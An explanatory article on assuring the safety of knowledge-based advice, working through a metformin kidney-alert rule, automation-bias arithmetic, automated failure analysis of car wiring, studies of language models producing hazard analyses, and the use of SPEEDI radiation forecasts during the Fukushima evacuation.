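# Assuring the safety of knowledge-based advice in medicine, nuclear plants and engineering design

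## What knowledge-based advice is and what assuring it means

A knowledge-based system, also called an expert system, is software that applies explicitly stored knowledge, such as rules, to the facts of a case. Many of these systems provide decision support, meaning they display a finding or suggestion and leave the decision and action to people, such as a doctor about to sign a prescription, an engineer checking a design, or the crew in a nuclear plant's control room. Here, "operator" means anyone who receives the advice and acts on it, whether or not they operate a machine.

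Some of the advice will be wrong, because rules go out of date, records contain mistakes, and experts disagree about the right answer. Anyone who has to approve such a system therefore needs to know whether the system and its operator together are safe enough for a stated use, and needs good reasons for believing the answer.

### One rule, from blood test to warning

Metformin is a common medicine for type 2 diabetes. In people whose kidneys work badly, it can raise the risk of lactic acidosis, a rare and sometimes deadly build-up of lactic acid in the blood. A doctor can treat this as a general caution, but a program has to be written with a specific threshold for kidney function.

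Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, describe a system that had one. It ran inside the electronic patient record of 36 primary care practices attached to two Boston teaching hospitals. A nurse or doctor enters the patient's age and weight, and the laboratory supplies the level of creatinine, a waste product that accumulates in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. From these the program estimates creatinine clearance, the volume of blood that the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute, with the Cockcroft-Gault equation:

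clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for a woman

A hypothetical 74-year-old woman who weighs 62 kg and has a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL has an estimated clearance of about 48. This system's threshold for metformin was 50, so the rule applies to her. When the doctor prescribes a drug covered by such a rule, the program changes the list of doses, the default dose or the default frequency on the prescribing screen, and highlights a link to substitute medicines. A second link shows the estimated clearance.

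Most knowledge-based systems share several parts, which *Patient facing decision support system for interpretation of laboratory test results* (2018) lists for a program that interprets laboratory tests. A database holds the facts about the patient. A knowledge base holds the rules and thresholds separately from the program that applies them, and experts change it through an editor. An inference engine applies the rules to the facts. An explanation system retraces the sequence of rules that led to a result, and a report generator turns the result into readable text.

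One rule can also use another rule's conclusion. *Exploring a Clinically Friendly Web-Based Approach to Clinical Decision Support* (2014) presents a prototype in which one rule infers that a patient is taking a tricyclic antidepressant if amitriptyline or nortriptyline is on the record. A second rule displays a comment if the patient is taking a tricyclic and has a history of depression. If the first rule omits a tricyclic drug, the comment never appears for patients on that drug, and nothing on the screen shows that it is missing.

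Advice also has to appear at a particular moment. In CDS Hooks, a specification from the health-data standards body HL7, that moment is a hook and the displayed suggestion is a card. The American research organisation MITRE lists opening a patient's record, selecting an order and signing an order as typical hooks. The same warning probably does more good while the doctor is still choosing an order than when the doctor is signing it.

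Keeping the knowledge separate from the program lets specialists read and correct it. For the Boston system, a kidney specialist, a pharmacist and a general physician reviewed the hospital's whole list of drugs and sorted about 356 entries by the degree of kidney impairment at which each one mattered. When the hospitals extended the system to outpatients, the designers switched off alerts for the 26 entries that concerned mild impairment, because they feared that doctors would stop reading the alerts if too many were trivial.

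The advice can become wrong even when every part of the system works as designed. The FDA (2016), the American drug regulator, told manufacturers to stop basing the metformin limit on blood creatinine alone and to use the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a better estimate of how fast the kidneys filter. The new labels rule out metformin below an eGFR of 30 and advise against starting it between 30 and 45. Clearance and eGFR are slightly different measures, but a patient with a value of 48 on both triggers the old Boston rule and not the new American limits. British guidance differs slightly from both. *Association of British Clinical Diabetologists and UK Kidney Association Joint Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2025) recommends a reduced dose below 45 and none below 30. Someone has to choose which of these rules the knowledge base holds and notice when that choice is out of date.

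### Learned models and automatic control

A learned statistical model would reach its advice differently. Its developers fit a large set of numerical weights to past cases, and the model then turns a new patient's data into, say, a probability of lactic acidosis. No line in it contains the number 50, so a kidney specialist has nothing to read and correct. Bloomfield and Rushby, two engineers with decades of work on safety-critical software, point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that assurance for ordinary software rests largely on understanding how it works. That understanding is mostly missing for learned components, which leaves testing from outside: random inputs, robustness checks, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that such tests provide very low confidence, and they would rather surround the learned part with a simpler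 checker that engineers can assure on its own.

The contrast is easy to exaggerate. A person can read any single rule, but several hundred rules that use one another's conclusions are harder to understand, and a readable rule may still be medically wrong.

Automatic control differs more fundamentally from decision support because it acts without waiting for the operator. An autopilot holding an aircraft at a set altitude moves the controls itself, so a wrong output becomes a wrong movement unless another device or the pilot intervenes. Decision support has no effect until the operator acts. This is the main reason for tolerating a higher error rate in advice than in control, but it applies only to the extent that the operator checks the advice.

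### Four uses, and an argument for fallible advice

In *Guest Editorial*, which introduced an issue of *The Knowledge Engineering Review* on safety, Robertson (1997) noted that a quick web search already turned up knowledge-based systems in applications where a wrong decision could kill people. He listed design (with analysis and testing), protection advice, operator decision support, signal monitoring and embedded systems. Embedded systems mostly belong to automatic control, but the other four are uses of advice, and the operator's role differs considerably among them.

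In design, the operator is an engineer who asks what would happen if a part failed, usually long before anyone can be hurt. Protection advice concerns measures to shield people from a danger, such as evacuating a district after a release of radiation. The official who receives it may have only hours to act and little other information. Operator decision support helps a person run a plant or treat a patient while events unfold. In signal monitoring, software tracks a stream of measurements, such as a heartbeat, and gives an alert only when something looks wrong.

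Robertson conceded that the information from many of these systems is "not guaranteed to be correct" but said this is not always bad. An imprecise answer may be good enough for the decision at hand, and occasional errors may be acceptable where a system supports operators rather than replaces them. In his view, whether there is a safety problem depends on the context of use, which should also constrain how engineers build the system and how they argue that it is safe. For neural networks, he added, the argument would have to be statistical, with particular attention to inputs unlike the training data.

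This two-page editorial asserts the point without demonstrating it, and the point depends heavily on the word "may". Occasional errors are acceptable if the operator catches enough of them, which requires time, some independent evidence and a habit of checking. A design engineer usually has all three, while an official with a radiation forecast and no working instruments has almost none of them, although both are formally just receiving advice.

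Seven years earlier, *Safe expert systems* (Fox, 1990) had set out what an advisory system would need to deserve that role. Some of the requirements concern performance. The system should recommend good decisions even from degraded data, which means judging how reliable its sources are and seeking alternatives. It should also cope when the problem itself changes, for instance from diagnosis to emergency treatment. The other requirements concern responsibility. People must be able to establish the reasons for an error afterwards, and, where practical, a skilled supervisor must be able to overrule the system. Fox was writing when the public was worried about catastrophes whose causes nobody could reconstruct. The explanation system in the metformin example partly addresses that worry. It can show that the rule fired at a clearance of 48, but not whether 50 was the right threshold.

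### Hazard, assurance, safety case

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard from the harm it can cause. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, Thomas (2013) defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that, together with worst-case conditions in the environment, will lead to a loss. An overdose displayed as a recommendation is a hazard even before it harms anyone, while a pharmacist may still stop it. If the doctor is in a hurry, the pharmacy is closed and the patient is frail, the overdose will harm the patient.

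Under this definition, half of the hazard lies outside the software. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that safety is a property of a system in its environment, which is why the American aviation authority certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself. The same metformin rule might be safe in a clinic where a pharmacist reviews every prescription and unsafe on a website that patients use alone.

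Assurance is justified confidence, based on argument and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It covers both how safe the system is and how sure anyone can be of that figure, which people often confuse. If a developer claims that a system causes fewer than 50 injuries per 100,000 recommendations, an approving body should treat the claim differently depending on whether the developer is 95% or only 60% confident in it. A safety case is a document that sets out a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. For the metformin rule, it would have to cover the source of the threshold, the accuracy of the recorded weights, what the program does when a creatinine result is two years old, and what doctors do when the warning appears.

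Testing whether the program applies its rules correctly covers only a small part of that list. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident in modern aircraft has been caused by software failing to meet its safety requirements. The failures came instead from requirements that missed or misjudged a hazard, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the fault of a single sensor. The pattern may not carry over exactly, because aviation has trained pilots and a long record to learn from, but a program that correctly applies an outdated drug threshold fails in the same way.

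### Counting the harm from wrong advice

The argument for fallible advice becomes easier to examine once it has numbers in it. Advice does harm when it is wrong, the operator follows it, and the action injures someone. So:

expected harms = number of recommendations × P(wrong) × P(followed, given wrong) × P(harm, given followed)

As an invented example, suppose a system issues 100,000 recommendations a year and 2% of them, or 2,000, are wrong. If operators follow 40% of the wrong recommendations, or 800, and 5% of those lead to harm, there are 40 cases of harm a year.

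The developers now halve the error rate to 1%, leaving 1,000 wrong recommendations. Operators notice that the system has become very good and check it less, so they follow 80% of the wrong advice. The result is 800 wrong actions and 40 harms, the same as before. The tendency to follow a computer's advice, or to trust its silence, against other available evidence is called automation bias. Experiments with doctors have measured it, but it need not cancel an improvement completely, and in many settings it may cancel very little. The example shows only that we cannot tell how many people the system will harm from an error rate measured on the software alone. In automatic control the third factor, the share of wrong outputs acted on, is close to 1 from the start, so engineers put nearly all their effort into the second, the error rate.

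Advice that should have appeared and did not needs a separate term, because there is no recommendation to count:

expected harms from silence = cases that needed advice × P(system silent) × P(operator also misses the problem, given silence) × P(harm, given missed)

Suppose the system stays silent in 10% of 10,000 such cases, operators overlook 30% of those, and 5% of the overlooked cases lead to harm. The term is then 15 patients. If unaided doctors would have overlooked only 20% of the same 1,000 cases, 10 patients would have been harmed even without the computer, and the additional five are due to operators trusting its silence.

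Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out this side of the problem for breast screening. The aid in their study marks suspicious features on an X-ray, and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. (It recognises patterns in images and is not a rule-based system, but the arithmetic holds for advice of any origin.) They considered only patients who have cancer, and split the reader's chance of missing it according to whether the aid had marked the right features:

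P(reader misses) = P(reader misses, given aid succeeds) × P(aid succeeds) + P(reader misses, given aid fails) × P(aid fails)

The values below are illustrative, though Strigini and colleagues consider their orders of magnitude realistic.

| Type of cancer case | Share in practice | Aid fails | Reader misses, aid having failed | Reader misses, aid having succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 18% | 14% |
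| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 90% | 40% |

Overall, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers. Making the aid ten times less likely to fail on the easy cases, which are nine tenths of the total, lowers the figure only to 18.7%, because readers do nearly as well on these cases when the aid fails as when it succeeds. The same improvement on the difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%. Even an aid that never failed would leave it at 16.6%, because readers misjudge some features that the aid has correctly marked. Reducing it further would take better readers or a better way of working.

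All this assumes that readers behave the same after the improvement. Strigini and colleagues warn that they may become complacent, or may learn to spot the aid's failures. They also warn against multiplying averages, and this applies to the harm formula above. If the software tends to go wrong in the cases where the operator cannot tell, the true number of harms is higher than the number calculated from the average rates. A careful analysis therefore divides the cases into classes and adds up the harm class by class. It should also distinguish harms by severity, because a simple count treats a rash and a death as equal.

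Neither term covers the loss that occurs when the operator rejects correct advice. A decision to dismiss an alert or recommendation is called an override, and it is the safeguard that Fox asked for. How well it works varies a great deal. Cho and colleagues found that prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 kidney alerts between 2009 and 2011. Clinicians reviewed 289 of the overrides and judged only 29.4% appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) covers warnings about drug interactions over the same three years in primary care practices of two Harvard teaching hospitals, and its reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate. Both samples lean towards prescribers who override often, so neither gives the rate for all doctors. A high override rate alone does not show whether doctors are ignoring good advice or filtering out bad advice.

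### When the event is rare

Monitoring systems and alerts usually look for problems that most cases do not have. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a system detects, and specificity is the share of problem-free cases in which it raises no alarm. When an alarm sounds, the operator wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that point to a real problem. This share depends on how common the problem is as well as on sensitivity and specificity.

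Suppose a condition affects 1 patient in 200, and a system for detecting it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Among 20,000 patients, 100 have the condition and the system detects 90 of them. It also raises false alarms for 5% of the other 19,900, or 995 patients. The operator sees 1,085 alarms and 90 are real, so the positive predictive value is about 8%, or one alarm in twelve.

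Perfect sensitivity would raise this only to 9%, whereas a specificity of 99% would raise it to 31%, because nearly all the alarms come from the large healthy group. The figure also depends on the mix of cases. In a trial where half the patients have the condition, the same system, with unchanged sensitivity and specificity, would be right in about 95% of its alarms. Trials often use such enriched sets because they would otherwise take years. In the breast-screening trial behind the work of Strigini and colleagues, the organisers chose a far higher proportion of cancers than in the screened population, where it is below 1%. Strigini and colleagues note that this may also change how readers behave. A reader who expects a cancer every few films treats an alarm differently from a reader who has correctly dismissed the last eleven alarms.

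Whether it is tolerable for only one alarm in twelve to be true depends on what people do in response. A pharmacist can dismiss a false dose warning in a few seconds. But if a false alarm sends a healthy patient to emergency surgery, somebody has followed wrong advice, and the first formula should include the resulting harms along with the others.

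## Finding failures in vehicle wiring at the design stage

When software helps engineers check a design, a false alarm usually does little harm, because an engineer can delete it from the report within minutes and nobody is driving the car yet. A failure missing from the report is more serious, because the manufacturer may then build it into every vehicle of that model.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a standard method for finding such failures. Engineers list the ways in which each part of a design can fail, work out what each failure would do to the whole product, and judge how much it matters. For a car's wiring, they ask what happens if a wire breaks or touches the metal body, or if a pump stalls. *Combining functional and structural reasoning for safety analysis of electrical designs* (Price, Snooke and colleagues, 1997) describes the usual scoring, in which engineers mark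 each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three marks to get the risk priority number, so a failure marked 9, 2 and 5 scores 90.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is repetitive but needs skilled people. Price and colleagues estimate that it takes a week for a simple headlight circuit with only 92 failure modes, and a large system can take months. Engineers therefore often leave it until late in the design, when changes are expensive.

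### Simulating a circuit without exact values

Price's group at the University of Wales, Aberystwyth, automated much of this work in a program called FLAME, which Jaguar and Ford tried out for more than a year. A rewritten version, AutoSteve, became a commercial product that Ford adopted internationally. Robertson presented the work as improving an established safety method without replacing it.

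The program imports the circuit diagram from the engineers' drawing software. Its library describes how each type of component behaves when it works and when it fails. A database lists the functions of each subsystem, such as "dipped beam", and the engineer links each function to the components that must carry current for it to occur. The engineer also supplies a sequence of events, such as switching the dipped beam on and then off.

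The program simulates the healthy circuit through these events and records which functions occur after each one. It then does the same with a copy of the circuit that has one fault, and reports any missing or unexpected function as an effect of that fault. The program repeats this for every failure mode of every component and takes the scores from reliability figures and the function database. If an effect is too complex to score, it leaves the entry blank for the engineer.

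The simulation is qualitative. It traces where current flows without calculating how much, so engineers can use it early in a design, before anyone has chosen wire lengths or fuse ratings. Price's *AutoSteve* reproduces a row from an airbag report in which the fault is a horn relay stuck open. As expected, the horn fails to sound in a crash. An engineer checking the horn might not think to check the airbag, but the row shows that the front airbag and belts also stop working, as does the warning lamp that should alert the driver.

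### One circuit by hand

In an example circuit, a relay controls a lamp. The relay is a switch that closes when current flows through its coil. Current from the battery passes through a fuse and can then reach ground (the car's metal body) by two routes, one through the driver's switch and the relay coil, and the other through the relay contact and the lamp.

Each part's resistance is zero, "load" or infinite. The coil and the lamp are loads. The driver's switch has zero resistance when closed and infinite resistance when open. The relay contact has infinite resistance until the coil carries current, and then zero. The fuse has zero resistance at first, but its resistance becomes infinite if current can flow through it to ground without passing through a load. The function "lamp lit" occurs when current flows through the lamp.

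Now suppose the wire between the relay contact and the lamp has rubbed through and touches the car body. When the driver's switch is open, no current flows in either the healthy or the faulty circuit, so the program finds no difference. The table shows what happens when the driver closes the switch. The program recalculates the current after each change and stops when there are no more changes.

| Circuit | Pass | Relay contact | Coil | Lamp | What changes next |
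|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 | Open | Current | No current | Contact closes |
| Healthy | 2 | Closed | Current | Current | Nothing |
| Faulty | 1 | Open | Current | No current | Contact closes |
| Faulty | 2 | Closed | No current | No current | Fuse blows, contact opens |
| Faulty | 3 | Open | No current | No current | Nothing |

In the second pass of the faulty circuit, current runs from the battery through the fuse and the contact straight to ground. This path has no resistance, so no current flows through the coil or the lamp, and the fuse blows. "Lamp lit" occurs in the healthy circuit but not in the faulty one, so the program adds a row to the report: if this wire shorts to ground, the lamp does not light when the driver switches it on. The program would have found no effect if the engineer's sequence of events had not included closing the switch.

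The method can miss a partial fault. Suppose corrosion lets only part of the current through the relay contact, so the lamp glows dimly. The nearest resistance available for the contact is "load". Some current still reaches the lamp, so "lamp lit" occurs in both circuits and the program again finds no effect. Price and colleagues name a partly corroded switch contact as a failure whose effect FLAME cannot identify.

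### What the list leaves out

An engineer can check the row for the shorted wire against the circuit diagram, but there may be no row for the corroded contact. Any tool that outputs a list has this assurance problem, because an approver who receives 92 correct rows cannot tell from them whether there should have been 93.

The harm also repeats from car to car. Price and colleagues say the lowest occurrence mark could mean a 1 in 50,000 chance of a fault over a car's lifetime. A fault that rare would still appear in about ten cars in a production run of 500,000. In the earlier formula for harm from silence, the design engineer is the operator who might have noticed the problem, but by the time the fault appears, the engineer has moved on to another car.

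For every component in the drawing and every failure mode that the library holds for it, the program checks whether any listed function changes during the listed events. This is an advantage over a tired person on the two-hundredth row, but each input may have gaps. Engineers at the car companies chose the failure modes in the library. They also choose the events, because a realistic circuit has too many combinations of switch positions to test. Nobody can be sure that the list of functions is complete, a weakness that Krause, Hesketh and Robertson (1997), in *Reliable and accountable system design*, find in any statement of requirements.

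The program takes the healthy circuit as its standard, so FMEA does not reveal a design that is wrong even when every part works. AutoSteve checks for this in a separate analysis, for which the engineer specifies when each function is allowed to occur. FLAME could handle about 85% of the circuitry in a 1990s car. The rest, mainly complex analogue circuits, needed numerical simulation. Price (1997) adds that some of the worst design problems come from interactions between subsystems, which analysing each subsystem separately can miss. Cars later relied more on software and on data buses, the shared lines that carry control messages, and the University of Wales Aberystwyth's *SoftFMEA Project* worked on the problems these raised.

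Another difficulty is that combinations of faults produce more rows than any engineer would read. For one car's exterior lights, with 214 possible single failures, AutoSteve found 6,735 single and combined failures with a likelihood above one in a billion. The program therefore drops a combination if its effect is the same as that of one of its faults, or just the sum of their effects. This leaves 342 rows. Price's example of an uninteresting combination is one fault that disables the main beam together with another that disables the dipped beam. Yet a driver who loses both beams on an unlit road is in much more danger than one who loses only one. The engineer can work this out from the two single-fault rows, but only by thinking to consider them together.

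### Reviewers and comparisons

Price and colleagues leave the engineer responsible for the report. They allow a couple of hours to review the headlight example, or a little over a minute per row. That may be enough time to catch many wrong rows, but reviewers can also reject correct ones. In one headlamp circuit, AutoSteve predicted that losing a ground connection would light eight lamps instead of two. The engineer first thought the model must be wrong, and accepted that the effect was real only after studying the direction of the currents on the diagram.

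Reviewers have less reason to spend time looking for missing entries than checking the existing ones. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) considers engineers who review hazard analyses written by AI. Checking existing entries has a clear end and produces visible progress, whereas a search for missing ones may turn up nothing. Siddique estimates that 60 to 70% of the effort therefore goes into checking. Siddique assumed this figure rather than measuring it, but the reasoning seems to apply equally well to a report from AutoSteve.

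One remedy is for engineers to write their own list of failures before they see the program's. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 80% of the important failures and the program finds 60%. If their misses are independent, the merged list contains 1 − (0.2 × 0.4), or 92%. If reading the program's list first narrows the engineer's search so that the engineer finds only 50%, the merged list contains 1 − (0.5 × 0.4), or 80%, no better than the engineer alone. These percentages are invented, and assuming independence is optimistic because both are likely to miss a subtle fault. Writing a separate list also loses much of the time saving for which companies buy the tool, so a manufacturer might reasonably require it only for airbags and brakes.

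Another check is to compare the program's report with one that engineers wrote by hand. Price describes AutoSteve's reports as comparable with those of an unaided engineer, and Ward and Price (2001), in *System Functional Safety Through Automated Electrical Analysis Design*, compare the two kinds of report. "Comparable" is a weak result because Price does not say how many failures appeared in only one of the reports. Even perfect agreement would show only that the program is as good as current practice, in which engineers doing FMEA by hand mostly consider one fault at a time.

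Known problems make a better test because the right answer is available in advance. In one aircraft design, the emergency switch for the cargo doors could also lower the landing gear, because current ran backwards along a shared wire. Price reports that AutoSteve found all such effects in the classic documented cases and reported no false ones. However, the developers already knew these cases, so the result is weaker evidence of how AutoSteve would perform on unfamiliar circuits.

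Incident records can also reveal failure modes that an analysis missed. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021) describe how a team of seven identified 36 failure modes in a lung radiotherapy service and compared them with two years of reported incidents. A car maker could make a similar comparison with warranty claims, but only after selling the cars.

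### Language models and the expert's list

With a language model, an engineer doesn't need a library of components and can describe almost any system in words to get a list of hazards, which might well include the corroded contact. But the engineer no longer gets a coverage statement, because nobody can say which failures the model checked.

Anyone judging such a list would want to know what share of the hazards on a good expert list the model found, and what share of the model's proposals were invalid. Studies from 2025 and 2026 give some figures for invalid proposals. Sound figures for the share of hazards found are much scarcer, and some studies used methods that make this share impossible to calculate.

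In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested four models on hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a plant diagram and asks what could cause each deviation, such as too much flow or none. The models produced worksheets from the same diagram, and the researchers compared these with a single worksheet prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to it, but only 19 to 37% of their scenarios were valid. The similarity score does not measure what share of the experts' hazards a model found. The models, which included GPT-4o, were old by the time the study appeared, and newer ones may do better.

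The most encouraging result comes from radiotherapy. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) used four language models to look for failures in an automated treatment-planning system that experts had already analysed twice. The second analysis listed 290 failure modes. The models proposed 190, of which the team discarded 44 (23%) as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates. The remaining 79 were in neither earlier analysis. The highest-scoring of these was staff skipping a quality check because they assume the software has already done it.

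Most of the new failures were minor, but they show that 290 entries from a specialist team did not cover every failure. Their average risk priority number was 36 by the experts' scores and 110 by the models' own, and only three exceeded the high-risk threshold of 125. The experts who judged the proposals had also prompted the models, so they probably deserve some of the credit. Because the team removed failures already on the earlier lists, the study cannot show how many known failures the models would have missed.

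In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), engineers look for control actions that would be unsafe in particular circumstances. Few reference lists exist for STPA, and *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) notes that there is no structured dataset of STPA results. The paper's recall of about 92% measures how much a model extracts from a given document, which is easier than thinking of hazards that nobody has written down. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports that all 156 potentially unsafe control actions in its analysis have a linked hazard and a safety constraint. This result is guaranteed because the program creates one slot for each combination of controller, action and type of error, then fills every slot. A second language model, acting as judge, reached an agreement of only 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

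Published examples can be incomplete too. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) tested whether a model could link hazards to the losses they might cause, using 75 pairs from the official STPA handbook. Some of the model's apparent errors were links that the handbook should have contained, such as one between needlessly exposing a bystander to radiation and physical injury to a bystander. Some studies instead ask experts to judge the output, as *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) did for a portable water plant. This avoids relying on a flawed list, but an expert judging coverage from the model's output faces the same difficulty as the engineer reviewing an AutoSteve report.

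*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a much better reference standard. Its 3,000 cases come from industrial car projects, and all concern a vehicle that produces drive force when it should not. Certified safety engineers had analysed the cases in workshops. Two engineers then reviewed each case for the benchmark, agreeing about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer settled the disagreements. However, each question states the malfunction and the resulting vehicle-level hazard, so the benchmark does not test whether the model can identify them itself.

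The model instead has to describe what would happen in a given traffic situation and rate the risk. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, usually identified the people in danger. Wu and colleagues describe the models' accounts as often plausible, but the best score for matching the experts' chain of causes was 0.20 out of 1. Another language model did the scoring, and its scores tracked those of engineers on a sample.

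The ratings were poor as well. Under the car safety standard ISO 26262, each hazard receives a level from A to D, or a lower rating if ordinary quality management is enough. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare levels the same weight as common ones. Across the nine models, 14.9% of the hazards that needed level A, B or C received the lowest rating. This rose to 41.0% when the prompt also told the models to write out their reasoning first. A hazard rated too low stays on the list but does not trigger the safety requirements for its proper level. Reviewing engineers should therefore check the hazards that the model gave the lowest rating at least as carefully as those it rated higher.

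## Radiation forecasts and evacuation advice at Fukushima

An official deciding whether to evacuate a town near a damaged nuclear plant can do harm with either answer, unlike an engineer checking a car's wiring. People who leave too late breathe in the radioactive cloud, or plume, but those who leave at the wrong moment may travel inside it when they would have been safer indoors. Moving bedridden patients is dangerous even without radiation.

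### From release to protective action

Forecasting software for these decisions starts with an estimate of how much of each radioactive substance is escaping and when. It combines this with data on wind, rain and terrain to simulate, hour by hour, how the material moves through the air. It then calculates how much reaches each place, converts this into a radiation dose, and displays the results as a contour map.

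To turn the map into advice, officials or software then compare the doses with intervention levels. Under Japan's guidelines in 2011, the criterion for distributing stable iodine was a projected dose of 100 millisieverts to an infant's thyroid gland. The tablets fill the thyroid with harmless iodine so that it absorbs less of the radioactive kind, and they work best just before or soon after exposure. Similar levels exist for sheltering and evacuation.

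Japan's program, SPEEDI (System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information), is a physical simulation, and officials apply the intervention levels to its maps. RODOS, which European institutes developed after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, covers more of the decision. It simulates the plume in much the same way, then estimates how much dose people would avoid through measures such as staying indoors for a day. In its original design, it uses stored rules to discard impractical combinations of measures, then ranks the rest using weights for dose, cost and public acceptance.

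Only the intervention levels, rules and weights form a knowledge base in the sense used here. A specialist can check these by reading them, but can check a simulated plume only by comparing it with measurements. Both kinds of program need the release estimate to calculate a meaningful dose.

### The missing release estimate

SPEEDI was supposed to receive its estimate from another program, the Emergency Response Support System, which predicts the course of an accident from data that the plant transmits. The government's emergency manual made SPEEDI's results the basis for discussing how to protect residents. Officials practised this in Fukushima Prefecture in 2008.

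A government committee reported on the events of 11 March 2011 and afterwards in *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, a chapter of its 2011 interim report, and in a chapter with the same title in its 2012 final report. The reactor data passed through a signal converter in a training building that had no emergency generator. There was a backup battery, but in November 2010 its connecting cable had turned out to be too short, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had still not connected it by the following March. The converter stopped at 14:47, when the earthquake cut the external power.

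A connected battery might have lasted only about two hours. In any case, the government's data line failed at 16:43 according to the text of the final report, or 16:34 according to its diagram. TEPCO had chosen this route after an earthquake and fire at another plant in 2007, when it gave each plant a direct link so that a fault at head office could not cut off all of them. Before that, it had sent the data from all its plants through head office.

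Radiation measurements could have partly replaced the estimate, but the earthquake and tsunami disabled 23 of the prefecture's 24 monitoring posts. The eight posts at the plant and the 14 monitors on its exhaust stacks also stopped working. The local emergency centre, about 5 km from the plant, lost its power and most of its communications. It had no air filters, and the staff abandoned it on 15 March as radiation rose.

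### Maps for an assumed release

Operators switched SPEEDI to emergency mode at 16:49 on 11 March. They had no estimate of how much radioactive material was escaping, so they followed the monitoring guidelines and assumed a release of one becquerel per hour. This is a token figure, since one becquerel is the amount of material in which one atom decays per second. Each hour they produced a new map forecasting two hours ahead.

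Such a map contains information because the simulated dose rate is proportional to the release:

dose rate at a place = release rate × dose rate there for a release of 1 Bq per hour

As an invented example, suppose the second factor is 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ microsieverts per hour for village A and 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ for village B. If the plant releases 10¹⁶ becquerels an hour, A receives 40 microsieverts per hour and B receives 10. If it releases 10¹⁴, they receive 0.4 and 0.1. Village A receives four times as much as village B in both cases, but the map cannot show whether anyone in either village needs to leave.

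One good measurement is enough to estimate the release. If a monitoring car finds 40 microsieverts per hour in A, dividing by 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ gives a release of 10¹⁶, and the program can scale the whole map to match. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government, began this work around 17 March and had its first dose estimates on 23 March.

Until then, the operators sent the unit-release maps to the science ministry, the nuclear safety agency's emergency centre in Tokyo, the commission, the prefecture, the local emergency centre and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. Because the normal data links were down, the local centre received faxes by satellite telephone and the prefecture received emails from the night of 12 March. The interim report found that only the prefecture's monitoring staff used the maps, to plan where to measure. The other recipients set them aside because the maps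 did not show actual doses.

Officials also ran calculations using more realistic assumptions about the release. The nuclear safety agency ran 45 between 11 and 15 March, and the science ministry ran 38 between 12 and 16 March. The agency's first results reached the Prime Minister's Office in the early hours of 12 March with a message that they were unreliable. Staff there treated them as reference material and did not report them to the prime minister.

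### The evacuation of Namie

The government drew its evacuation zones as circles around the plant. The committee later compared each order with the plume's predicted direction on the hourly maps.

| Order | People affected | Predicted direction of the plume |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 21:23 | Evacuate within 3 km, shelter out to 10 km | Out to sea until 05:00 |
| 12 March, 05:44 | Evacuate within 10 km | Out to sea until noon, then south, west, and northwest to north by 18:00 |
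| 12 March, 18:25 | Evacuate within 20 km | North at first, then mostly out to sea until 10:00 the next day |
| 15 March, 11:00 | Shelter from 20 to 30 km | Southwest, then west to northwest until 02:00 the next day |

About 78,200 people lived in the evacuation areas and 62,400 in the sheltering area, according to *Response to the nuclear emergency*, part of the Japanese government's report to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The first figure includes a smaller zone around a second nuclear plant nearby.

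On the morning of 12 March, the town of Namie moved its administration to Tsushima, a district in the northwest of the town, and sent residents there or to places at least 10 km from the plant. Asahi Shimbun's *Without SPEEDI, residents fled in direction of radiation* follows one of them, Kazushige Takahashi, who drove to Tsushima with his wife and son. Tsushima lay several kilometres outside the 20 km circle, and most evacuees thought only about their distance from the plant. On 14 March, after a second reactor building exploded, people were still cooking and children were playing outdoors.

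On the morning of 15 March, the mayor decided to move everyone farther away, to the city of Nihonmatsu. The final report found that those who set out at around 15:00 probably travelled in the same direction as the plume. Many people leaving Minamisoma, on the coast to the north, probably did the same on their way through the village of Iitate. That evening a monitoring car in Namie, about 20 km northwest of the plant, measured 330 microsieverts per hour.

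The public saw its first SPEEDI map on 23 March. By mid-April the agencies had almost agreed to release the unit-release maps but to withhold the calculations with assumed releases, on the grounds that these would confuse people. The chief cabinet secretary overruled them on 25 April, and all the results were online by 3 May.

### Would a map of direction have helped?

The *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) by the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations concluded that local governments and residents could have chosen a better time or direction to leave if they had had the radiation forecast maps. The committee's *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) had already conceded that the evacuation zones might have been the same even with the maps.

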